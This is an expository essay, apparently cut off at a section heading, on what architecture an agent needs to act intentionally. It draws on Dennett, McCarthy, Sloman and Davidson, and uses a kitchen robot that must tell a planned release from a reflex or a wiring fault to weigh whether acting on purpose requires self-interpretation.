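# Intentional action and the design stance: what architecture an agent needs to act intentionally

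## What is intentional action, and what does it mean to ask about it from the design stance?

Intentional action is what an agent does on purpose, such as making tea or posting a letter. It excludes what merely happens to the agent, such as slipping on ice, and what the agent does by accident or reflex. The topic goes back to Aristotle, but its modern form owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Their work of the 1950s and 1960s differed in many respects, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, both took intentional action as basic and explained action in general in terms of it. Most theories since then start from the agent's mental life, including its reasons, its wants, and its knowledge of what it is doing. Another approach starts from the engineering question of what one would have to build into something for it to act on purpose.

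### Doing and happening

When a woman raises her arm, her arm goes up. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the problem its best-known form by asking what remains of her raising it if we take away the arm's going up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* contrasts her with a tickled sleeper, whose arm also goes up but who has not raised it.

The verb "to do" doesn't reliably distinguish intentional action from other behavior. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article gives the examples of coughing, sneezing and blinking, which are all things we say people do. But a cough may be caused by dust in the throat, or it may be a deliberate hint to a colleague to stop talking.

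What counts as action also depends on what it is being contrasted with. A fire is active when it burns a log, but a cat stalking a bird acts in a sense that the fire does not. A long philosophical tradition also sets apart what humans do intentionally, like making phone calls or knitting a sweater, and treats it as an exercise of reason. Not everyone accepts that intentional action requires reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on one reading of the *Zhuangzi*, a classic of Chinese Daoism, Butcher Ding reaches his highest skill by ceasing to think about what he is doing.

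Whether somebody acted intentionally also depends on how one describes what they did. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar he doesn't know is there. He flipped the switch and turned on the light intentionally, but he alerted the burglar unintentionally. For Anscombe and Davidson, these are descriptions of one event, which counts as an action because it is intentional under at least one of them. Alvin Goldman held that an unintentional action may instead be a separate action that the intentional one "generates". On either view, one has to specify the thing done before asking whether it was done intentionally.

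Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something, which is different from doing something on purpose. A belief that the kettle is on is about the kettle, and a wish for rain is about rain, whether or not anyone formed them on purpose. To avoid confusion, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Intentional Systems* (1971), wrote "Intentional" for the aboutness of beliefs and desires and "intentional" for the narrower notion of what one intends to do.

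Intentionality, in the sense of being about something, is easy to confuse with intentional action because reports of both share a logical feature. Dennett's rough test for Intentional language is that swapping one name for another name of the same thing can make a true sentence false. For example, someone may believe that the morning star is bright without believing that Venus is. Reports of intentional action behave in the same way, as the burglar case shows. But a system might have states that are about things and still never do anything on purpose, so showing that it has such states is not enough to show that it acts intentionally.

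### Dennett's three stances

Dennett's paper is about prediction. He imagines playing against a chess computer and asks how one might work out its next move.

One way to predict what a computer will do is to learn its program and follow the instructions by hand. This is an example of the design stance, in which we divide a system into functional parts, assume that each does its job, and work out what the system will do. The prediction holds only as long as nothing breaks. The parts may be large or small, from strategy-generators to multipliers to single transistors. We take the same stance towards a typewriter when we expect its bell to ring near the margin, and towards a shrub when we expect hard pruning to thicken it.

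Someone taking the physical stance ignores functions and predicts what a machine will do from its actual physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, one could predict the chess computer's moves this way by tracing the input energies through the circuits until a piece of type struck the paper, but nobody could do it in practice. People generally reserve the physical stance for breakdowns whose cause is easy to find, such as a computer that is unplugged or flooded. It is also the only stance from which one can predict a malfunction that the designers did not build in.

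Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict by either method. A human opponent does better to ask which move would be most rational given the machine's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), the rules, and the information it has, which might include the opponent's weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. This is taking the intentional stance, and Dennett says it is a small step from there to calling the information beliefs and the goals desires. The method is precarious because it assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so either a blown component or a flaw in the program can make the prediction wrong.

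One person can consistently take all three stances towards the same machine, using the intentional stance as its opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. Dennett regards the choice as pragmatic, and leaves open in this paper whether the computer "really" has beliefs. The stances classify ways of predicting a system. Which of its movements, if any, the system makes on purpose is a narrower question, which Dennett set aside by using the small letter.

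### Predicting a design and producing one

Someone who takes Dennett's design stance looks at an existing artefact or organism in terms of what design or evolution has fitted it to do. A designer usually has a different problem, because the machine does not exist yet. In *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy*, John McCarthy (2006), one of the founders of artificial intelligence, contrasts Dennett's stance with what he calls the designer stance. Someone who takes the designer stance asks how to make the machine, and in particular what kinds of knowledge, belief or planning a computer system needs to behave intelligently.

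McCarthy at first used "design stance" in two senses. In a draft from Stanford University's archives, McCarthy (1990) used it for the builder's task of deciding which mental states would be useful to a machine and how to realise them in data structures. McCarthy (1996), in *What has AI in Common with Philosophy?*, listed Dennett's three stances and added a "functional" one, for asking what a thing does without regard to its physics or composition. His example is a motel alarm clock, which a guest can use without noticing whether it is mechanical or electronic. He had previously called this the design stance too, and a footnote thanks Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at Birmingham, for correcting him. Readers of this literature therefore have to check which sense a writer intends.

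Chess shows how different the questions are. An opponent of Deep Blue, the program that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov, could simply treat it as a rational player. McCarthy was struck that the program's internal language could not express that it was a chess program that considered many more irrelevant moves than a human does, let alone draw conclusions from that fact. Its designers saw no need for this. The question of which capacities, if any, would create such a need matters to a builder but not to an opponent.

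In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) turns the builder's question into a programme for philosophy. He proposes asking how many kinds of mind there are and how their architectures and capabilities differ, instead of asking what a mind is, as philosophers used to. He pictures a space of possible designs alongside a space of possible requirements, or "niches", and expects that more than one design will generally meet a given set of requirements. This should concern anyone who applies the method to intentional action. If an engineer built a robot that acted on purpose and contained a certain component, it would show that a design with that component can work, but not that every design without it must fail. A claim that an agent *must* have some part in order to act intentionally therefore needs a separate argument.

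*The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) separates two ideas in Dennett's notion of the design stance. In the "teleological design stance", the interpreter assigns purposes and functions and assumes nothing about a designer, while in the "intentional designer stance", the interpreter supposes that some other rational agent assigned them. The first stance is enough for treating an old flat-iron as a doorstop, whatever its maker had in mind. Similarly, engineers investigating a gas explosion may conclude that an electrical switch functioned as a detonator, though nobody designed it to be one. Other cases require considering the maker. Certain Babylonian vessels contain iron and copper and could have worked as batteries, so an interpreter who looks only at what they are good for would call them batteries. An interpreter who also considers what the makers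 may have believed could conclude instead that the vessels held sacred scrolls and that the metals were meant to protect the scrolls from divine terror.

Vermaas and colleagues therefore count four stances, where Dennett had three. Both of their design stances interpret a thing that already exists, so their intentional designer stance is different from McCarthy's designer stance, despite the similar names. Their division shows something relevant to action: a function can serve someone else's purpose. Sloman observes the same of animals, much of whose behaviour serves the community or the gene pool rather than the individual. So a movement can have a purpose even if the mover doesn't make it intentionally.

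### Architecture and internal events

An agent's architecture consists of its parts, what each does, and how information and control pass between them. *Architecture-Based Conceptions of Mind* (Sloman, 2002) defines it similarly, by the number and types of components and what they contribute to the capabilities of the whole. Sloman means the large-scale division of labour, like that of a big organisation, and only secondarily the layout of a chip or a brain.

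The components can be parts of what software engineers call a virtual machine, rather than separate physical objects. A chess program, for example, runs on physical hardware, but its events, such as choosing a move, need not correspond in any simple way to events in the circuits. Some philosophers object that such events cannot cause anything, because physical causes already fully account for what happens. Sloman thinks this treats causation as a sort of fluid in limited supply. Poverty can cause theft, though neither is a concept of physics. If causal claims are claims about what would happen under which conditions, a complete physical explanation leaves room for other causal explanations.

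An internal event is a change inside an agent that can affect what the agent does, such as a signal, an urge, a step in a plan, or an error. Sloman conjectures that in a human-like agent such events arise in three layers of machinery, which may have evolved at different times. In the reactive layer, a response follows as soon as its trigger occurs, unless another reaction blocks it. The deliberative layer can represent several possible actions and choose between them before performing any. The third layer, which he calls meta-management, monitors and evaluates the agent's own internal processes and to some extent redirects them. An alarm mechanism, which extends the reactive layer, receives input from every part of the system and can interrupt any part. It has to be quick, so it works by matching patterns and will sometimes be wrong. Insects may have only the reactive layer, and rats may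 lack meta-management. Sloman presents all this as speculation about overall structure, but it names parts that a theory of intentional action may need.

### The robot and the cup

A kitchen robot is holding a chipped cup, still hot from the dishwasher, over a waste bin. A "release" signal occurs inside the robot. The gripper opens, and the cup falls and breaks.

The signal may have come from the robot's plan to throw out damaged crockery, with opening the gripper as the last step. It may have come from a reflex that fires whenever a sensor gets too hot, which the designers installed to protect the gripper's rubber pads. Or a worn cable may have shorted and put the same voltage on the same wire. The gripper opens the same way in all three cases, so a film of the drop would not show which one occurred.

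The electrical fault looks like something that happened to the robot, and only someone taking the physical stance could have predicted it. The reflex is harder to classify. It serves the designers' purpose rather than the robot's, and in Sloman's terms it is purely reactive, yet an onlooker could predict it from the intentional stance by attributing to the robot a desire not to overheat. The planned drop is the most likely to be an intentional action, though this also depends on how it is described. If the robot had no information that the chipped cup was an heirloom, it may have thrown away a chipped cup intentionally but destroyed an heirloom by accident.

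What would make any of the drops intentional? The main candidate answers are these:

- According to causal theories, the robot's own mental states, such as a desire to be rid of the cup and a belief that letting go will achieve this, must cause the movement in the right way.
- Planning theories, which draw on the work of Michael Bratman, give the central role to an intention, a state that settles what the robot is going to do and that does not reduce to beliefs and desires.
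- Teleological theories require that the drop have a true explanation in terms of the robot's goal, and deny that such an explanation has to cite a cause.
- Anscombe's account requires practical knowledge, meaning that the robot knows what it is intentionally doing without having to observe itself.
- On a behaviour-only view it is enough that one can reliably predict what the robot does by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whatever its architecture.
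- The self-interpretation account requires that the robot class the release signal as its own decision, as opposed to a reflex or a fault, and use that classification in what it does.

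## Why might acting intentionally require an agent to interpret its own internal events?

A designer has plenty of reasons to want a kitchen robot that can tell its own decisions from its reflexes and faults. John McCarthy and Aaron Sloman gave many of them, but neither claimed that an agent must interpret itself to act intentionally. An argument for the self-interpretation account can therefore use their description of the machinery, but it needs other support for the claim that self-interpretation is required, not just useful.

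### Having choices and knowing about them

McCarthy (2000) came at the subject through free will, which he thought useful robots would need. He distinguished having choices from being conscious of them, and held that an agent needs more internal structure to be conscious of its choices than merely to have them. He wrote the choices of an agent P in a situation s as a set:

Poss(P, s) = {x | Can(P, x, s)}

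The set contains every result x that P can achieve in s. According to McCarthy, in the most important case it depends only on P's causal position in the world, not on P's internal structure.

To make "can" precise, he modeled the world as a system of finite automata, simple machines that change state in step and send each other signals. To find out what one automaton can do, we disconnect its output lines and send our own signals to the rest of the system instead. The automaton can bring about a condition if some sequence of those signals would produce it.

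In McCarthy's example, automaton 2 holds a number that starts at 0. At each step, the number grows by whatever automaton 1 sends plus twice whatever automaton 3 sends. Automaton 1's rule makes it send a 2 at the first step, so the number jumps to 2, and since it never falls, it will never be 1. Automaton 1 can still put automaton 2 in state 1, because the number would have gone to 1 if automaton 1 had sent a 1 instead. Automaton 3 can't, because the 2 from automaton 1 takes the number past 1 whatever automaton 3 sends. All three automata are deterministic, and none represents anything about itself.

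What an agent can do also depends on where we draw the boundary between it and the world. If we draw it at a person's joints, he can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint motions would carry him over. If we draw it where nerve impulses enter the muscles, he can't, though he can still ride a unicycle. McCarthy also imagined drawing it behind an "organ of will" that makes decisions and sends them to the rest of the brain, but he admitted that nobody can define such an organ precisely.

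In the cup example, whether the short in the worn cable happened inside the agent depends on where the agent's boundary is. The short was inside if the boundary is the robot's casing, but outside if it is the planner's output. An account that asks whether the robot took a signal as "its own" therefore needs some answer about where the robot begins and ends. McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, conceded that the boundary may be somewhat arbitrary for computer systems, though he thought that for humans it was pretty clearly the skin.

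Whether an agent is conscious of its choices depends on what it knows about Poss(P, s), the set of options open to it. A typical chess program scores its legal moves one at a time and picks the best, without reasoning about the set as a whole. Human players do reason about the set, and call a position "cramped" when few of the available moves are safe. Similarly, a robot that can think about its options may conclude that it has too few and arrange to have more next time.

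McCarthy thought that a very simple system could manage the basic case, which he summed up as "I can, but I won't" and credited to Sarah McCarthy, aged four. In his logical notation, the heart of it is:

Can(Result(a, s), s) ∧ Result(a′, s) <good Result(a, s) → ¬WillDo(a′, s)

In words, if the agent can reach the situation that action a leads to, and action a′ leads to a worse one, then the agent won't do a′. The formula has no term for the agent. McCarthy left it out because the agent is reasoning about its own actions, and he saw no difficulty in putting it back. Still, the omission shows how little this kind of knowledge involves. A robot could know which actions are open to it and which it will reject, but it would also need facts about its own internal states to tell whether its gripper had just opened because of a choice or a short circuit.

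### What a robot should observe in itself

In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) defined consciousness of self, for AI purposes, as a program's possession of certain kinds of facts about its own mental processes. He thought robots would need many such facts. The definition doesn't cover what it feels like to be the program. If there are felt qualities that resist any functional description, McCarthy expected robots to match all human behaviour without them. The self-interpretation account can also do without such qualities, since it requires only a certain sort of processing.

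In his 2004 notes, McCarthy listed things that people observe in themselves and that machines might usefully observe too, including intentions. Someone may intend to walk home but be ready to accept a lift, or intend to retire to Florida at 65 and keep that intention for decades. An agent may also notice that it has incompatible wants, or why it is doing badly. McCarthy wished that SNARK, a theorem-proving program, could observe that it was slow because it kept proving equivalent lemmas. In other papers he added that a robot should be able to recognise when it can't answer a question from memory, so that it looks for the answer elsewhere. It should also be able to ask whether it has just made a wrong decision and can still reverse it.

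These facts concern intentions, wants and decisions rather than voltages. McCarthy noted that people can observe their intentions but not the state of their brains at a more basic level. A computer could have far more access, since its designers can let the program read all of its own memory. But in the cup example the plan, the reflex and the short all put the same voltage on the same wire, so even a complete log of that wire's voltages would not distinguish a decision from a fault. The robot would have to work out the difference from what else was going on inside it.

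McCarthy had a design reason for describing the robot at this higher level. According to McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, some aspects of a machine's state are irrelevant to its mental state, so the builder should not simply equate the two states. He also advised builders to keep intentions distinct from goals at first, because they might find important differences and could always merge the categories later.

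McCarthy came closest to discussing intentional action when he wrote about reflexes. He noted that reflexes and other automatic mechanisms control some of our behaviour. We rightly regard reflexive actions as not deliberate, he said, and we keep trying to control them better. A coach, for example, helps a baseball player analyse his swing and improve the reflexes in it. McCarthy said he was a sucker for knight forks in chess, and thought he needed to think more when one came up. To make such improvements, an agent has to know which of its movements are reflexes. But McCarthy did not say that a movement is deliberate *because* the agent regards it as deliberate, and the self-interpretation account needs something close to that claim.

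### Where self-interpretation would sit in Sloman's architecture

In Sloman's scheme, the robot needs only the reactive layer for its heat reflex, but it needs a deliberative layer to choose between throwing the cup away, gluing it and putting it back in the cupboard. Meta-management could detect that the robot has spent ten minutes failing to decide what to do with one cup, or that the heat reflex keeps ruining plans that involve hot dishes, and then change the robot's approach.

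If the robot interprets its own internal events anywhere, it does so in meta-management. But it can compare options and choose one with only its deliberative layer, so an agent without meta-management could still make choices. The self-interpretation account has the awkward implication that such an agent doesn't act intentionally, whereas a rival could argue that choosing is enough. Sloman's architecture is compatible with both positions because it specifies which parts an agent might have, but not which of them intentional action needs.

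Sloman preferred the design stance to Dennett's intentional stance because the intentional stance assumes that the system is rational. With the design stance, one can study how a system acquires, stores and uses information without assuming that it does so sensibly. For example, an onlooker can predict the robot's heat reflex by assuming a desire not to overheat, but someone who studies the design will find a sensor, a threshold and a wire, which will keep working against the robot's plans until somebody changes them. Telling a decision from a reflex matters most when parts of an agent conflict, and an observer who assumes a single rational agent can easily miss the conflict.

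### The argument

The case for the self-interpretation account can go like this:

1. The same movement can come from a decision, a reflex or a fault, and only a movement that comes from a decision is a candidate for something the agent did on purpose.
2. If an agent does something on purpose, the movement is the agent's own doing and not merely something that went on inside it.
3. A movement is the agent's own doing only if its origin in a decision makes a difference to the agent, for example to whether it carries on, corrects itself or tries to undo the result.
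4. The origin of a movement can make such a difference only if the agent classes its internal events by kind and uses the classification.
5. Classing one's own internal events and using the classification is self-interpretation.
6. So an agent can act intentionally only if its architecture is capable of self-interpretation.

McCarthy and Sloman give good reasons to think that complex agents contain different kinds of events that can lead to the same movement. Any theory of action begins with the ordinary contrast between what an agent does and what happens to it. Most of the disagreement is about premises 3 and 4.

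A robot could respond in the same way whatever caused it to drop a cup, and this case suggests why the origin might have to make a difference to the agent. After a planned drop, the robot marks the cup as disposed of and reaches for the next one. It does the same after a drop caused by a short in the cable or a heat reflex. An engineer with the wiring diagram would find three kinds of event, but the robot treats them alike. A defender of the account would say that this robot cannot take anything to be its own doing, so when we say it dropped the cup on purpose, we are relying on a distinction that only we have drawn.

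A critic can reply that many things are true of an agent without the agent registering them. A man can be tired without noticing, and perhaps he can also act on a decision without in any sense noting that he did. McCarthy and Sloman don't answer this objection, because neither was trying to show that the origin must matter *to* the agent. Support would have to come from philosophers who connect acting with understanding oneself, such as David Velleman, who holds that agents aim to make sense of what they do.

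A more technical objection is that wiring alone can make a movement's origin matter, without any classification. Suppose that whenever the planner sends a release signal, it also moves on to the next step of its plan, and that the heat reflex and the short have no connection to the planner. The robot then continues its plan after a planned drop but not after a drop caused by the reflex or the short. The movement's origin affects what the robot does, even though nothing has classified the signal.

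A defender of the premise that intentional action requires self-interpretation might call fixed wiring a very primitive form of classification, but then almost any well-organised machine would interpret itself. The defender would do better to argue that wiring handles only the cases its designers foresaw. Suppose a robot's planner signals the gripper to release a cup and moves on to the next step, but the signal never arrives. The robot then reaches for a second cup while still holding the first. To recover, it has to find out what happened to its own command, and it can't learn that from a fixed connection. This argument supports the premise more strongly for agents that cope with unforeseen internal faults than for agents that live simple lives and seldom go wrong.

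### Interpretation and feedback

Many machines respond to their own internal signals. The motor in the gripper, for example, compares the actual position of the fingers with the commanded position and keeps turning until the two match. This is feedback, not self-interpretation. Interpretation differs from it in three ways.

First, a robot that interprets a command classifies it, assigning it to one kind when it could have assigned it to another. The motor controller treats every command alike and only measures how far there is still to go.

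It can also be wrong. There has to be a difference between what the signal is and what the robot takes it to be. McCarthy's example of a low battery captures this well. A machine may know that in any situation where its battery is low it will be aware of the fact:

Knows(Machine, (∀s′)(LowBattery(s′) → Aware(LowBattery(s′))), s)

Or it may know that this doesn't hold, perhaps because a sensor has broken, and then the formula inside "Knows" is negated. Either way, the machine distinguishes between having a low battery and knowing that it does. A robot that could make the same distinction about its decisions would know that it might mistake a short circuit for a decision.

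Finally, the agent itself has to use the result. Many household appliances show a fault code that a technician looks up in a manual. The appliance has classified an internal event, and the code can be wrong, but if the code doesn't change what the appliance does, only the technician uses it.

Prediction may be part of interpretation, but it isn't enough, as Evans (2022) argued for perception in *The Apperception Engine*. He built a program, modelled on Immanuel Kant's theory of experience, that takes a short sequence of unlabelled sensor readings and constructs a theory that explains them as coming from lasting objects whose attributes change according to general laws. An interpretation that makes sense of the readings can still be false, because experience in Kant's sense purports to represent the world accurately but can fail to do so.

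Evans was concerned with making sense of the outside world, and he sets volitions and intentions aside in a footnote. But his distinction also applies to internal events. A robot could learn that its gripper opens shortly after a release signal and predict the opening perfectly, without any view about where the signal came from. To interpret the signal, the robot would have to connect it to something more lasting, such as a plan it adopted earlier and has not abandoned.

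McCarthy doubted that a robot needs special equipment to interpret its own internal events. He thought that being aware of being hot is similar to being aware that the room is hot, and that self-awareness is continuous with awareness of other things. On this view, the robot could use the same machinery that it uses to identify cups, provided that some of the inputs came from inside the robot.

### The release signal, step by step

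Suppose that the designers fit the robot with a monitor that works in a short loop:

1. A release signal appears on the gripper's wire.
2. The monitor collects evidence from inside the robot, including which step of the current plan is due, what the heat sensor reads and which components report having sent a signal.
3. The monitor classes the signal as a decision, a reflex or a fault.
4. The planner uses the classification to choose what to do next.
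5. The monitor compares later evidence with what it would expect from an event of that kind, and reclassifies the signal if they don't match.

The gripper opens in each of the three cases, but the rest of the loop runs differently.

| | Plan | Reflex | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "Release" is the next step, and the planner reports sending it | The heat sensor is over its limit, and the planner reports nothing | No step is due, the sensor reads normal, and no component reports a signal |
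| Classification | Own decision | Reflex | Fault |
| Next action | Mark the cup as thrown away and reach for the next item | Return to the plan for the cup if any of it survives, and let hot crockery cool first in future | Stop the arm and call for repair |
| Evidence that would change the classification | The planner's records show that it had already abandoned the plan | The heat sensor turns out to be stuck | A delayed report from the planner arrives |

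Suppose that the robot is about to throw the cup away, and the worn cable shorts an instant before the planner sends its signal. Because "release" is due, the monitor mistakes the short for the planner's command and classes it as a decision. The robot wanted to drop the cup, was about to do so, and believes that it did. But the short opened the gripper, so it would be odd to say that the robot dropped the cup on purpose. The robot must class the signal as its own decision, and that decision must also be what moved the gripper. Self-interpretation is therefore at most one requirement among others, and the conclusion of the numbered argument is no stronger than that.

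The opposite mistake is a bigger problem for the account. The planner sends the release signal as planned, but its report to the monitor gets lost. The monitor finds no sender, so it classes the signal as a fault and triggers a repair. If an action is intentional only when the agent classes the signal that caused it as its own decision, then the robot didn't drop the cup on purpose. That is hard to believe, because the robot chose to drop the cup and did so as planned. People also misjudge whether they brought about a movement, and a theory of action shouldn't count the movement as unintentional every time they do.

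The account does better if it requires only that the agent be *capable* of self-interpretation. The robot in this case would then qualify, because its monitor works even though it got one signal wrong. The numbered argument ends with a claim about capability, but its premises, read strictly, require a classification every time. A defender would have to weaken them to say that an agent whose movements are its own doing generally keeps track of where they come from. This version is easier to defend but explains less, because it describes what sort of agent could drop something intentionally without explaining what makes a particular drop intentional.

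### Before the movement or after it

The designers could put a gate on the gripper's wire that stays shut until the monitor has classified the signal as a decision, or they could let the signal run straight to the gripper and have the monitor classify it afterwards. With the gate, interpretation helps to produce the action, as a strong version of the self-interpretation account requires. A weak version requires only that the agent interpret the event at some point, possibly after the movement is over.

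The heat reflex has to open the gripper before heat damages the rubber pads, so the gate can't apply to it and the designers would have to route it around the gate. On the strong version, the planned drop then differs from the reflex because only the planned drop depends in part on the robot taking the signal as its decision.

The weak version has a problem with timing. Suppose the planner opens the gripper, and the power fails before the monitor has classified anything. If the drop needed a later classification to be intentional, the power cut made it unintentional after the cup had already left the gripper. It would be strange if pulling out a plug could stop an earlier act from having been deliberate. A supporter of the weak version can retreat to capability here too, and say that the robot would have classified the signal correctly had the power stayed on, but then the interpretation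 itself plays no part in the action.

Elisabeth Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, examines how reliable people's conscious states about their own agency are and what causal role those states play. These questions are separate. If the robot's monitor only keeps records, it could classify every signal correctly without ever influencing a movement. A monitor that controls a gate influences every planned movement, even if it often makes mistakes. Evidence that agents describe their actions accurately therefore doesn't show that the descriptions help cause the actions.

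It is easier to believe that interpretation helps cause action over longer periods. According to *Modeling Long-Term Intentions and Narratives*, the stories that complex agents like us construct about ourselves causally affect what we do. These stories put events far apart in time into a causal order, and without them many of our decisions would end in "stifled indecision". Someone who sees her evening classes as part of becoming a nurse may keep going in bad weather because she sees them that way. But this is evidence about complex agents' long projects, and it doesn't show that a person needs a story about herself to do something as simple as putting a cup in a bin.

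In McCarthy's middle-scale example, Pat is driving to work when he becomes aware that he needs cigarettes and is about to pass a shop that sells them, so he stops. McCarthy wrote this as a rule whose conditions are Pat's awareness of the drive, the need and the shop, and whose result is the stop. Pat's awareness of what he is doing and what he needs helps to produce his action, as the strong version requires.

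The same example is also evidence against the strong version. McCarthy remarked that Pat could presumably get to work without much awareness that he was driving there, because the drive is habitual. Yet Pat drives to work on purpose, even when he isn't thinking about it. If so, some intentional actions involve little self-interpretation, and the agent interprets himself only when something interrupts the routine. A defender of the strong version could limit it to changes of course. Pat's stop for cigarettes would then depend on his interpreting himself, and his ordinary drive would count as intentional because he could interpret himself and take control of it if he needed to.

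### Who interprets the interpreter?

A critic may suspect that the monitor is a small agent inside the larger one. If the robot acts intentionally only because a monitor interprets its signals, and interpreting is itself an intentional act, then a second monitor must interpret the first one's signals, a third must interpret the second's, and so on without end. In that case, no robot or person could ever act intentionally.

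The regress starts only if interpreting is itself an intentional action, and the defender need not claim that it is. A person doesn't usually decide to recognise a cup; her visual system classifies it. The monitor can classify a signal in the same way, as a process in the robot rather than something the robot does on purpose.

The defender should also show that the monitor consists of parts simpler than the agent whose behaviour they help explain. Dennett made this style of reply familiar in the philosophy of mind. It replaces the clever inner agent with a team of less clever ones, and repeats this until each does something a machine obviously can do. The robot's monitor divides easily into four such parts. One looks up which step is due. Another compares a temperature with a limit. A third checks whether any component has reported sending a signal, and a fourth applies a rule to these results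 and stores one of three labels. None of these parts acts intentionally or interprets anything by itself, and none needs a monitor of its own.

The robot often doesn't know that the label is correct. It can check the label against later evidence, as the loop does, but it can stop when further checking would gain nothing. McCarthy saw little use in a sentence such as "I am aware that I am aware", taken by itself. He expected much more from sentences of the form "If X happens, I will be aware of Y". For the cup robot, one useful sentence would be "If the cable shorts while a release is due, I won't notice." The robot could then have the planner confirm every release, without adding a second monitor above the first.

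This answer stops the regress, but it also makes the monitor simple enough to fit into a cheap appliance, since it needs only four small routines and a stored label. A coffee machine could use one to tell a user's command from a sensor fault and respond differently to each. The account doesn't imply that such a machine makes coffee on purpose, because it treats self-interpretation as necessary for intentional action but not sufficient. The machine may lack the plans, wants or choices that intentional action also requires. But when the monitor is this simple, it is harder to see why adding one should turn a robot that merely carries out its plans into a robot that acts intentionally.

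### Useful or required?

If the engineers remove the monitor and leave everything else in place, the planner still compares the options, chooses to throw the cup away and works out the steps. It sends the release signal at the right moment, the gripper opens and the cup lands in the bin. A critic will say that the robot still acts on purpose and has only become worse at coping with faults, just as a person who drives on a dark road without headlights is still driving.

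Critics of this requirement can cite working models. *Intentional architecture* describes an artificial agent, built from simulated neural populations, in a toy world of coloured objects and paints. The agent has desires to see particular colours and beliefs about how each paint changes an object's colour. It uses these to plan sequences such as loading paint, reaching and applying it. It also detects when each state has met its "condition of satisfaction", for example when the agent sees the colour it was after, so it can tell when it is finished. An agent could detect that an intention has succeeded in this way without being able to tell that a certain internal event was an intention and not a glitch. Many people would still be inclined to say that such an agent paints things on purpose, if any artificial agent does.

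AI researchers have also defined intentions formally without reference to self-interpretation. In belief-desire-intention frameworks, designers specify what counts as a belief, a desire and an intention, then use these definitions to build agents and explain their behavior. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) argues that intention has more aspects than computational research has traditionally assumed. A defender of the self-interpretation account could welcome this claim, since an entry in a list labelled "intentions" may fall well short of an actual intention. But showing that intention is complex doesn't show that it involves self-interpretation.

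The defender can better reply that the stripped robot acts, but not intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beings without the capacity for intentional action seem able to show genuine agency. The stripped robot could be one of these, since it pursues ends and chooses means. But it has no way of treating a movement as its own rather than as something that happened to it. If a short circuit jerks its arm while it is reaching for a plate, the robot may carry on from the new position as though it had moved there by choice.

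Few people will object to this reply if only simple robots fall into the lower category. But if dogs and toddlers do too, because they don't class their own internal events, then the account implies that a dog doesn't fetch a stick on purpose, and most people would sooner reject the account than accept that. Pacherie points to a related difficulty, that philosophers who take human intentional action as their model struggle to say anything positive about more elementary kinds of agency.

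An engineer could compare the two robots by running them for a month in a kitchen with unreliable wiring. The robot with a monitor should break fewer cups and recover sooner from its accidents. That result would support McCarthy's and Sloman's reasons for building robots with monitors, but it wouldn't show whether the other robot had ever thrown a cup away on purpose. If its owner found a bin full of chipped cups and asked why, a natural answer would be that the robot had been clearing out the damaged ones. That answer describes what the robot was trying to do, and doesn't depend on whether it could recognise its own decisions.

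## Is it enough that an agent's own beliefs, desires and plans cause what it does?

"It was clearing out damaged cups" gives the robot's reason for dropping them. In 1963 Donald Davidson asked what makes such an explanation true, and his answer became the basis of the causal theory of action. According to this theory, an agent's beliefs and desires must cause its movement in the right way for it to act on purpose, but the agent doesn't have to interpret any of its internal events or recognise those beliefs and desires as its own.

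### Davidson's "because"

Many philosophers, influenced by Wittgenstein, denied that reasons are causes. They held that giving someone's reason redescribes what he did so that it fits a familiar pattern. For example, we understand why a driver raised his arm once we learn that he was signalling a turn. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, agreed that reasons redescribe actions but thought that someone could have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. A man may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will help, yet exercise only because a friend dared him to. Davidson saw no good way to explain the difference between having a reason and acting for it except to say that a reason someone acts for causes the action.

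He called the reason that does this work the "primary reason" and gave two conditions for it:

- An agent's primary reason for doing something, under a given description, consists of a favourable attitude to actions with some property and a belief that this action, so described, has the property.
- The primary reason for an action is its cause.

The favourable attitude, or "pro attitude", may be anything from a lifelong principle to a passing whim, and the agent needn't approve of it. Davidson imagined a man who has always had a yen to drink a can of paint but never thinks it would be worth doing, even when he gives in.

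Two of Davidson's replies to the standard objections to treating reasons as causes matter to a designer. One objection was that beliefs and desires are lasting states, whereas the cause of the driver's arm going up at a particular moment should be an event. Davidson answered that the event was the driver noticing his turn coming up. The other objection was that causes imply laws, and nobody knows a law that connects wanting something with doing it. Davidson accepted that we have no such law and never will have a precise one, but he argued that a cause doesn't require a law in those terms. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The hurricane caused the catastrophe even though no law connects events reported on those pages. Similarly, the laws that cover an action might be neurological or chemical and contain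 no reference to reasons. So even if an engineer could trace the opening of the robot's gripper entirely in voltages, a belief and a desire could still have caused it.

People usually know why they are doing something without observing themselves, and critics of the causal theory also argued that nobody could know a cause in that way. Davidson replied that people can be wrong about their reasons. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and be mistaken about which motive made him do it. On the causal theory, his real reason is the one that caused him to act, even if he thinks it was the other. He might therefore misinterpret his own motive, if he interprets himself at all, and still have poisoned Charles on purpose.

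This theory requires a fairly modest architecture. The agent needs attitudes toward kinds of action, beliefs about which actions are of those kinds, a way to notice events such as an approaching turn, and a way for all of these to move its limbs. It also needs something that puts a desire and a belief together. Arguing against a proposed law of action in a later essay, Davidson pointed out that an agent may want something, believe that a certain action is the best way to get it, and simply fail to connect the two. The kitchen robot has all these parts even after the engineers remove its monitor.

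### The climber

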